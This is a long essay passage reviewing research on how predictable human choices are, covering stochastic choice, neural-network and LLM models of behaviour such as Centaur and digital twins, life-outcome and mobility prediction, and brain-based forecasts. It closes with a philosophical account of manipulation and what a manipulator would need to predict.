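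In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue that people are inconsistent because their judgement is noisy and the options are close in value, as the logit rule and the drift-diffusion model predict. They agree that some people like to randomise when offered the option, but deny that this explains ordinary inconsistency.

Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility explained little once they accounted for whether a question was hard. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the hard questions all involved very small differences in utility and the easy ones large differences, with nothing in between. Knowing whether a question was hard therefore already gave most of the information about how close the options were. When Alós-Ferrer and colleagues added 30 pairs of lotteries with intermediate differences in a new experiment, people became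 less consistent as the difference shrank.

They also let the same people randomise for free, and the mixtures people chose did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. This counts against the idea that people vary their answers to produce a mixture they want. Few people randomised when it cost money. In another of their experiments, 165 of 221 participants never paid for a coin toss.

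Both sides may be right about different situations. The reanalysis by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues covers choices repeated far apart, whereas the best evidence that people vary their choices intentionally comes from choices repeated in a row. People seldom face the same choice three times within a minute, so noisy judgement probably matters more for predicting everyday behaviour. Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose mixtures, and found that noisy choice accounted for most of the mixtures. A taste for mixing and an inability to compare the options each had some support, but together they explained a small share.

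Noisy judgement is not necessarily random. When two options are nearly equal, a very small influence can tip the choice, and an observer may not know what that influence was.

### Repeats that people do not notice

Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, looked for such influences by repeating choices without telling the players. They used the Horizon Task, a game with two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. The computer dictates the first four plays, so the experimenter controls what the player has seen. The player then makes either one or six free choices.

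When people have six choices left, trying the less familiar machine can help them choose better later. At the first free choice, people pick the machine with the worse record more often when they have six choices left than when they have only one. Psychologists call this extra variability "random exploration", although whether it is random is the question at issue.

Wang and Wilson split the noise in people's choices, meaning whatever the standard model of the task leaves unexplained, into a part that stays the same when a game repeats and a part that does not. Each of the 65 students in the main analysis played about 65 pairs of games. The two games in a pair were several minutes apart and had identical first four plays and payouts. The standard model uses each machine's average payout and how often the player has seen that machine. If a student also avoided any machine whose latest payout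 was low, the model would count this habit as noise, but it would push her the same way in both games. Influences unrelated to what she saw would generally differ between the two games.

The students contradicted themselves less often than they would have if all the noise in their choices had been new each time. The repeatable part made up about 14% of the variance of the noise, with a 95% interval from 5% to 29%. This estimate is a lower bound on the deterministic share, so the random share is at most about 86%. In simulated data, the method underestimated the typical size of the repeatable part by about 32%. If it did the same with the students, the repeatable part's true share would be closer to a quarter.

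The rest of the noise may still have causes. Wang and Wilson mention where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting, and what they remembered from earlier games. They give the example of a man who avoids his favourite restaurant on evenings when he sees a former partner going in. A researcher who never noticed the former partner would record his choices as random.

Both kinds of noise grew by about the same proportion when players had six choices left instead of one. Wang and Wilson suggest that players may then give less weight to the payouts they have seen. If that weight halves, every other influence on the choice, repeatable or not, becomes twice as strong relative to the payouts. A person's choices can therefore become harder to predict from the payouts even if her brain produces no extra randomness.

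### Fitting far more flexible models

Repetition shows that some of the noise has a pattern, but not what the pattern is. Another approach is to look for the pattern by fitting a very flexible model to all the data. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this for the Horizon Task in *Random Exploration is Random*, with data from 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. The computer dictated the choice in more than half of those trials, and the main analysis uses the first free choice in each of 169,376 games.

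The standard model has three adjustable numbers: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a preference for the left or right side, and the amount of decision noise. Luo and colleagues compared it with seven neural networks, some of which took in all the information about a game at once and others the plays in order. If the extra variability in long games depended in a complicated way on what players had seen, the networks should have captured some of that pattern and outperformed the standard model most in long games.

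The networks fit better than the standard model. The best network had a McFadden's pseudo-R² of 0.385, compared with 0.217 for the standard model. This measure is 0 for a model based only on how often people choose each side and 1 for a model that predicts every choice with certainty. On average (a geometric mean), the standard model assigned a probability of about 58% to the choice people actually made, compared with 65% for the best network and 50% for a coin toss.

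Accuracy improved much less:

| Data used | Model | One free choice | First of six free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | Standard | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Everyone pooled | Networks, average | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Individuals identified | Standard | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Individuals identified | Networks, average | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Each person's first game | Standard | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| Each person's first game | Networks, average | 82.8% | 75.3% |

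Accuracy depends only on which option a model rates most likely, so a network that gives the machine a person chose a 90% probability scores the same on that choice as the standard model that gives it 70%.

Identifying individuals improved the networks' predictions by 2.0 percentage points in short games and 2.2 in long ones, so the gap between the two stayed at about 6 points. These networks therefore could not find a pattern in the recorded data that explained the extra variability in long games. That variability also shrank over the six free choices, as exploring became less valuable. People may be able to adjust the amount of such noise to suit the situation, but it would still be random.

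Luo and colleagues claim more in their title than in their discussion, where they say the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity". Their networks were given only behavioural data, and no model of that kind can rule out causes in attention, boredom, eye movements or the state of the brain. If a brain state fully determined the choice but left no trace in the earlier plays, these networks could not distinguish its effect from noise.

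The networks could also have missed some patterns in behaviour. The average person played about 122 games, and the networks trained on about 97 of them, which may be too few to learn a rule that only one person follows. Luo and colleagues also tested whether earlier games affected later ones, and found little sign of it. But the networks in that test carried over only the dictated plays from earlier games, not the person's free choices, which are the obvious place to look for a habit.

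The first-game result is weaker than it looks. It is meant to show that the gap exists before people have had time to develop strategies, but the networks' test set contained only a tenth of the first games, or about 140. If half were short games and half long, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 7.5 points.

### Comparing a theory with the best possible prediction

Researchers can also use these networks to judge the standard model by its completeness, the measure Fudenberg and colleagues proposed. Their method of finding the best achievable prediction needs many identical cases, which most data from outside the laboratory lack. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a simpler method, which uses the predictions of a flexible machine-learning model in place of the best possible ones.

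On the Horizon Task, the standard model has a pseudo-R² of 0.217, compared with 0.385 for the network, so it is about 56% complete. The true figure may be lower, because a better network might exist. At least 44% of what was predictable in these choices had therefore been mistaken for decision noise.

Completeness also helps a researcher decide how to improve a model. Fudenberg and colleagues tested how well cumulative prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses differently and distort probabilities, predicts how much people say lotteries are worth to them. Its predictions were typically wrong by about 8 units of money, but it was 95% complete, so another formula using the same facts about the lotteries could hardly do better. To reduce the error much further, a researcher would need other facts, such as who is answering.

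A flexible theory can score well just because some version of it fits almost any data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) therefore proposes a version of the measure that accounts for all the predictions a theory allows, not only its best fit. A theory then gets less credit for fitting people's actual choices if it could also have fit many other patterns of choice.

### Adding facts about the person

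Giving the networks each player's identity raised their accuracy in long games of the Horizon Task from 73.1% to 75.9%. The pretrained model that Aguiar used had more varied information about each person. It predicted one type of economic choice from the others, which cut the average error by 17%.

That gain looks larger if a prediction within two rows of the person's own switching point on the list counts as correct. By that measure, the typical answer was correct 40% of the time and the model's prediction 71% of the time. Aguiar then built a much simpler model on top of the pretrained one, using a single utility formula for risk, delay, losses and sharing. By the same measure, it was correct 66% of the time, and 63% when Aguiar fitted the formula without any answers from the type of choice being predicted.

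Nearly all the useful information came from people's other choices. Their age, income, education and scores on reasoning tests added very little. So a researcher who uses only demographic facts may leave unexplained a lot of variation that the same person's other decisions would explain.

Most of the average error remained, however. Some of it may be chance, and some may come from facts that the other choices and personal details don't reflect, such as how a person felt when she reached that question. A better model might also remove more of the error.

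### Trying to be random

A person who wants to be unpredictable may try to choose at random, but people are not very good at this. Someone who writes down imaginary coin tosses usually switches between heads and tails too often, because a long run of heads does not look random to her. If she switches 60% of the time, a predictor who always expects a switch will be right 60% of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied their completeness measure to sequences of heads and tails that people made up to look random. For each of the 128 possible runs of seven, they could find the best prediction of what people would write next. The best psychological theory they tested achieved 24% of the possible improvement over guessing. A simple table of past sequences therefore captures regularities that the theories mostly miss. A low completeness score is compatible with small regularities, because even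 the best prediction might be only slightly better than guessing.

In the 1950s, engineers at Bell Laboratories built machines that exploited regularities in people's choices. David Hagelbarger's machine guessed which of two options a person would choose. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against visitors and staff, a small advantage but far more than luck would explain.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version. It sorted the rounds into eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether she had switched between them. For each situation, it stored whether she had stayed with her choice or switched the last two times that situation arose. If she had done the same thing both times, the machine guessed that she would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

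A player who kept track of the machine's memory could beat it three times out of four. Whenever the machine predicted that she would repeat a move, she would do the opposite and win. The next time the same situation came up, the machine would guess at random, and she would repeat her new move. That gave her an even chance of winning the round and led the machine to predict that she would make the move a third time. This is Scriven's strategy of working out the prediction and violating it. The player uses no randomness, and she does better than she would by tossing a coin, which would win only half the rounds.

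The coin, by contrast, has the advantage of working against every predictor. In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan to choose among options with fixed probabilities. The best probabilities depend on the payoffs. Suppose a smuggler can cross a border by a bridge or a tunnel, and a guard can watch only one of them. If he catches her, she pays a fine of 2 on the bridge or 1 in the tunnel. If she tosses a fair coin, he can watch the bridge every time and collect 1 on average. If she takes the bridge with probability 1/3, he collects 2/3 on average wherever he watches.

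She could roll a die and take the bridge on a 1 or a 2. The guard could then know her psychology, her past crossings and her exact strategy, and still collect no more than 2/3 on average. If she tries to randomize in her head, she may use each route in the right proportion but in a predictable order. For example, if she never takes the bridge twice in a row, he can watch the tunnel after every bridge crossing and catch her each time.

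Experienced professionals make a milder version of this mistake. Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in major tennis matches in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). Servers won about as often when serving to one side as to the other, as good mixing requires, but they switched between the two too often for the order to be random.

Whether someone mixes, meaning that they give different answers when the same decision is repeated, is partly a stable trait. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make each of several decisions 20 times, with one of the 20 counting for payment. According to the survey by Agranov and Ortoleva, some people mixed in every kind of problem, both lotteries and games against others. They did so even where mixing could only reduce their expected winnings, as when one answer is right 70% of the time and the best plan is always to give it. Others gave the same answer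 all 20 times. A predictor who knows which type a person is can judge how confident to be, even if he cannot tell what a mixer will do next.

A coin toss can protect a person from a predictor even if the coin is not fundamentally random. How it lands depends on its speed and spin, which are not facts about what she wants or believes, and neither she nor the predictor knows them before the toss. He may still be able to predict that she will toss the coin and whether she will follow the result. In a field experiment by the economist Steven Levitt, which the survey also describes, people facing difficult decisions could use a coin toss as advice, and they tended to follow it.

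## How accurately people are predicted in practice

Researchers have measured how accurately they can predict people's moves in games, survey answers, school grades, movements and button presses. The scores are hard to compare because 94% accuracy can be worthless for one question and 60% can be an achievement for another, depending on how well a forecaster could do without knowing anything about the individual.

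Accuracy can be a misleading measure when the outcome is rare. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest discussed below, researchers tried to predict which families would be evicted. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of the families in the contest's training data were evicted. Someone who predicts "no eviction" for every one of those families is right 94% of the time but identifies none of the families who will be evicted. Suppose a second forecaster looks at 100 families, six of whom will be evicted. He names six families and is right about two. He is wrong about the other four he named and the four he missed, so his accuracy is only 92%. But a third of the families he names are evicted, compared with 6% overall, so a charity that can pay the rent for six families should use his list.

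### Choices in psychology experiments

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta. They used transcripts from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did, in order. Binz and colleagues trained the model on transcripts from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest.

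They scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. Raising *e* to minus this average turns the score back into a typical probability, which gives these figures:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
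| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar type of game with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

The percentages can be compared only within a row, because the experiments differ in how many answers a person could give. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The typical gain was modest, from 57% to 64%, and close to the gain from neural networks in the Horizon Task study.

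Some of that gain may come from Centaur adapting to each participant. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur's input includes the participant's earlier choices, so its predictions can reflect individual habits, such as rarely trying the unfamiliar machine.

People also took longer over choices that Centaur predicted with less certainty, and its uncertainty explained response times better than the other models' uncertainty did. This fits the drift-diffusion model, in which close decisions are slow. It suggests that Centaur's predictions are often uncertain because the person found the options close, and not just because the model failed to capture something.

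Critics doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that it still did much better than the specialised models when the instructions lacked crucial information. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicts best. When they deleted the instructions altogether, it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they also deleted the description of what happened and left only the sequence of choices, it beat those models on two. Centaur did best with the original text, so it was making some use of that text.

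In another version, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur mostly ignored the order and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding took this as evidence that Centaur does not follow instructions. This test seems to be weaker evidence than the others, because the transcript showed a participant who did not always press J, so a good predictor of that participant should also have ignored the order.

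Liu and Ding suggest that Centaur exploits simple patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. These patterns are good evidence about what a person will do next, as they were for Shannon's machine. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans produced it. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind but a smaller one for a forecaster, whose main concern is situations where the old patterns stop holding. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports failures in such situations, with the model behaving in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions.

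### Simulations of named individuals

A "digital twin" is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using information about that person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues made the idea prominent with *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and compared the model's answers with the person's own.

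*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises the twins' results as normalised accuracies. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the twins scored 0.83 when given only the interview and 0.86 when survey answers were added. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make choices about money.

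Normalised accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, meaning how often they give the same answers when they retake the survey. The adjustment is reasonable, since people change some of their answers for reasons that no interview could reveal, but it makes every score look better. Suppose a man repeats 80% of his answers. A model that matches 72% of them has a normalised accuracy of 90%. Guessing the most popular answer to every question might match 60%, which becomes 75%. The adjustment widens the gap between the two from 12 points to 15, though the shares of his answers predicted correctly are still 72% and 60%.

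Predictions can also be more accurate than the person is consistent. The woman who takes drink A on a random 80% of mornings has a 68% chance of making the same choice on any two mornings. Someone who always predicts "A" is right 80% of the time, so his normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or 118%.

The next large study, Twin-2K-500, used questionnaires instead of interviews. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Twins built from these answers were 72% accurate on questions held back for testing, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. The normalised accuracy is 88%, which implies that people's own earlier answers would have scored about 82% as predictions. The study did not test a model given only demographic facts.

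Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in total. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions, playing each person's digital twin.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
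|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here, as in the Twin-2K-500 study, is one minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Bad forecasts can still score high on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly along the scale, someone who always gave the middle answer would score 0.75. Real answers are not spread so evenly, but random answers still scored 0.629. Twins given over 500 of a person's answers scored 0.014 higher than twins given no information about the person, which is about 4% of the distance between random answers and perfect ones. Their advantage over twins given only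 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance.

The twins do better on correlation, which measures whether people who give higher answers than others also have twins who give higher answers than other twins. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. A model given only their similar demographics might predict 3 for both. With more information, it might predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still off by one point, but together they now correctly show which person feels less in control. This would help someone who only needs to choose the more promising of two people to approach.

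Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across each person's answers to different questions. A model can score well on that measure by predicting that almost everyone agrees with some statements and almost nobody agrees with others. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is what a forecaster needs to tell people apart.

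The twins' main fault was that their answers were too alike, varying less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer differed on average by 0.175 from the answer the same model gave with no personal information, but by 0.252 from the real person's answer. The twins' answers were also too well informed and too rational. The twins tended to answer correctly on factual questions that many people got wrong.

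Peng and colleagues tried other ways of building the twins, including newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off did best, raising the correlation to 0.232. Twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, even though Centaur was trained on millions of human choices. Its base model, Llama, may have been too weak, or the new questions may have differed too much from the experiments it was trained on.

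The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Correlations were lower for political questions and for questions where one answer would make a better impression on others.

Later studies have found similar problems. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, to build personas from people's backgrounds and their answers before 2023. It then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. The personas came closer to the overall spread of answers, especially on stable attributes and values, but remained limited at predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from text they had written. Many models had low average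 errors simply because they guessed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

Aguiar's model used people's past answers to predict their economic choices far better than the typical answer did, so these results do not show that past answers contain little information. But the model was also given 100 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting, so it could learn which past answers mattered for that question. When Aguiar shuffled those 100 answers, the advantage disappeared. The twins had no such examples and had to infer from general knowledge what a person's 500 answers implied about a question nobody in the data had yet answered. A forecaster who can first ask a hundred other people the question may therefore do much better than the twins did.

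### Groups and individuals

A forecaster can predict a group's overall choices exactly without knowing how any particular member will choose. Suppose 60 of 100 voters will choose candidate A and the other 40 will choose B. A pollster who knows only these totals picks 60 voters at random and predicts that they will vote for A and the rest for B. His forecast of A's share is exactly right, but on average he predicts only 52 of the 100 individual votes correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). If he had predicted A for every voter, he would have got 60 votes right.

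The digital twins show a milder form of this. Their average answer to a question was about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten randomly chosen people. This costs very little and might be useful for learning what the public thinks, but it would not reveal what any particular person thinks.

Centaur's simulated players can also resemble a human population without any one of them matching a particular person. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play the Horizon Task by itself, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. In another game, its simulated players varied in how they learned, much as real players do.

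Some uses only require predicting how a group will choose. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to supply 25 artificial participants for each of fifty experiments, so that AI agents could develop theories of choice without recruiting people. It then checked the theories against ten human experiments by comparing how often each option was chosen. A shopkeeper can order stock using this kind of forecast, but winning over one reluctant juror requires predicting how that particular person will respond.

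### Life outcomes

The Fragile Families Challenge tested predictions about people's lives over several years. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. There were 12,942 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine through interviews, tests and home visits. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15:

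- the child's school grades
- the child's perseverance, or "grit"
- whether the family was short of basic necessities
- whether it had been evicted
- whether the child's main carer had been laid off
- whether the carer had taken part in job training

The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest, which is easier than forecasting before any outcomes are known. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by

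*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors if every family gets the average)

A forecaster who predicts the average for every family has an *R*² of 0, and a perfect one has an *R*² of 1. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because *R*² is based on squared errors, a forecaster who scores 0.2 still has a typical error √0.8, or 89%, as large as that from predicting the average for everyone. At 0.05, it is 97% as large.

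A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something closely related. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They mostly failed on the same families, particularly those with unusual outcomes, such as children with very high or very low grades.

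These shared failures show that changing the algorithm would probably not have helped much. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) interprets them as an intrinsic limit, but all the teams had the same data, so the failures don't show that these families would have been unpredictable to someone who knew other things about them.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went to find out what the data had missed. They interviewed 40 of the families about their lives, choosing many of them because the best algorithm had been badly wrong about the child's grades. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

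expected squared error = variation among people with identical records + error in estimating the average for those people

Suppose two children have identical records, but one averages 2 on the four-point grade scale and the other averages 4. The best single forecast for both is 3, which gives a squared error of 1. If an algorithm predicts 3.4, the average squared error rises to 1.16. Lundberg and colleagues call the extra 0.16 learning error and the original 1 irreducible error, in the looser sense in which irreducible error depends on what somebody recorded.

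The interviews revealed several sources of that first part. Some events happened after the last data collection. For example, Bella (a pseudonym) had a happy childhood until her father died, her mother became depressed, and her grades collapsed. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75, against a forecast of 3.15, and it recovered when his mother made him work upstairs again.

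Other facts existed early enough to use in the predictions but were missing from the data or recorded too crudely. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. When asked how close she was to her mother, Hennessey had chosen the lowest option, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights, being thrown out of the house and crying in class. Her grades averaged 1.25, less than half the forecast of 2.71.

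These stories are plausible, and the person leading each interview did not know the child's grades or the forecast. But it is easy to explain a surprising result afterwards, and some children keep up their grades after losing a parent. The interviews also don't show how much of the error each source caused. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a few missing questions that would have made the predictions much better overall, and what mattered differed from child to child.

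Recording more facts about each child reduces the variation in outcomes among children with identical records, but it can increase the learning error because the algorithm has more to estimate from the same number of children. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even 1,000 variables and their interactions in pairs would give an algorithm 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the Challenge had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Adding more children would reduce the learning error but leave the variation among children with identical records unchanged.

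### Where people will be

People's movements are much more regular. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song and colleagues studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The records showed which phone mast handled each call or message, and so roughly where the person was. The team wanted to know how often an ideal algorithm could predict the right mast for the next hour, given everywhere the person had been before.

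They first estimated the entropy *S* of each person's movements, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is once you know the history. It was typically about 0.8 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice between 2⁰·⁸, or 1.7, equally likely places. A result from information theory called Fano's inequality then gives the highest possible accuracy, Π:

*S* = *H*(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1)

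Here *N* is the number of places the person visits, and *H*(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π). With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, Π is about 93%. This was the typical value, and almost everyone had a Π of at least 80%, even among people who travelled long distances.

The 93% figure is an upper bound on how accurately someone's location could be predicted from phone records alone. People sometimes misquote it as the accuracy an algorithm achieved in predicting human behaviour. The simple rule of guessing the place where the person usually is at that hour was right about 70% of the time. A predictor who had also read the person's diary might exceed 93%.

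Much of the predictability of people's locations comes from people staying where they are. If a woman changes location four times a day, a forecaster who always says that she will be where she was an hour ago is right for 20 hours out of 24, or 83% of the time, but misses every journey she makes. In *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2017), Edin Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard instead asked where a person would go next, rather than where she would be in the next interval. Using location data from 604 people, they estimated that the next location could be predicted correctly at most about 71% of the time.

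### Choices read from brain activity

*Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon et al., 2008) tested whether brain scans can predict a choice. Fourteen people lay in a scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt like it. They watched a stream of letters and reported which one was showing when they decided which button to press. Using patterns of activity near the front of the brain, an algorithm could predict the button up to seven seconds before that moment. The activity itself may have come as much as ten seconds before the decision, because the scanner's signal is delayed.

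The scan's accuracy was only about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The scanner may also have been picking up mostly traces of the person's last choice, rather than an early decision about the next one. People are bad at choosing randomly, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a person's previous button press predicted the next one about as well as the scan did. In a 2013 study, Soon and colleagues let people choose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and could predict the choice about four seconds ahead with similar accuracy.

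Electrodes inside the brain allow more accurate predictions over shorter periods. Itzhak Fried and colleagues (2011) recorded from single neurons in 12 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. Using 256 neurons, they predicted a person's decision to move with more than 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person reported making it. The method requires brain surgery and predicts when someone will act.

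All these choices were also arbitrary, since nothing depended on which button a person pressed. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with ones that decided which charity would receive a real donation. The readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity before a spontaneous movement, appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the ones that mattered. A forecaster would learn far more about whether someone will accept a job next month from that person's friends than from a brain scan.

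### What makes people easier to predict

Forecasts are most accurate when the person has already faced nearly the same choice. In Aguiar's experiment, the model predicted about 70% of answers to within two rows when it had all of a person's other answers, including those to closely related questions. When Aguiar hid every question of the same kind, its success rate fell to 46%, against 40% for predicting the typical answer. People's choices about delay and sharing money still helped predict their choices about risk, but the model had lost most of its advantage.

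The digital twins also had trouble with novelty. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with the preselected option, in a classic experiment that their training data probably described. They did not show it in a new experiment on the same effect. A good score on well-known questions may therefore be weak evidence of accuracy in situations that nobody has written about.

Accuracy probably also falls the further ahead the prediction is, though the evidence for this is less direct. A person's hourly location is easier to predict than a grade six years later, but the two are too different for time to be the whole explanation. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be generally hard to predict, except over very short periods such as a day, or when an outcome closely follows its own past values. A longer record of the person also improves accuracy. *Predictability of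 Complex Systems* reports that forecasts of scientists' careers have much larger errors for junior scientists than for senior ones, who have left more evidence of how they work.

More data has improved predictions when it was the right kind. Aguiar's model came within two rows of a person's choice 45% of the time when given five of their other choices, and 70% of the time when given 25. Given only demographic facts and test scores, it came that close 32% of the time, which was worse than predicting the typical answer for everyone. In the Fragile Families Challenge, adding thousands of variables to four well-chosen ones improved predictions only a little. The twins did about as well with a summary of a person's answers as with the full record, which was ten times longer.

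New kinds of data may still make predictions more accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and found that a language model could predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The Fragile Families teams had no such models in 2017, so a contest today might produce better scores, though better analysis of essays still could not have predicted the death of Bella's father.

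## What a manipulator gains from predicting people

Unlike a forecaster, who only needs to predict what a person will do, a manipulator wants to influence it. Predicting what she would do without his interference only helps him decide whether to act. To choose what to say or do, he has to know how she would respond to each option.

### What counts as manipulation

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Good arguments and threats at gunpoint can do this too, so philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the example of Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya with reasons and is unwilling to force her. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do,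 make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they share.

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising as films portray them, but none of Irving's tactics completely prevents Tonya from reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a milder version, in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This would cover a surgeon who steers a patient towards an operation by mentioning the 90% survival rate instead of the 10% death rate. It does not cover nagging, because the target can easily notice it.

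Others treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a bad reason, as Iago does when he makes Othello suspect his wife. But a teenager can nag his parents for a new phone without deceiving them about anything.

Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. On this account, manipulation lies between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. But pressure cannot explain all manipulation, because misdirection works without it.

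Several philosophers therefore count an influence as manipulation if it involves either trickery or pressure. Noggle has since proposed that both work by getting the target to make a mistake. With trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief or emotion, and with pressure, it is acting against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks people call an influence manipulation when it resembles operating a machine.

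A manipulator needs to predict different things depending on whether he is tricking someone or pressuring her. To trick her, he must know what she will conclude from false evidence, which can be easier if she reasons well. Iago, for example, needs Othello to draw the obvious conclusion from a planted handkerchief. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation exploits people's ability to respond to reasons instead of bypassing it. To pressure someone, a manipulator must know what she would hate to lose. Coercion generally requires the least knowledge of the individual, because a terrible enough threat works on almost anyone.

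### Forecasting what someone would do

A fact that predicts a choice may be useless for changing it. Suppose the woman who takes drink A after a good night's sleep and B after a bad one also arrives late after bad nights. A waiter can then predict her drink perfectly from the time she arrives. But if he wants her to take B, delaying her at the door will not help, because her lateness does not affect her choice.

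The manipulator needs to know what a person would do if he delayed her, made option B cheaper, or told her that option A had run out. Each requires a separate forecast, and he can test only one each morning. He never sees what she would have done that morning if he had tried something else.

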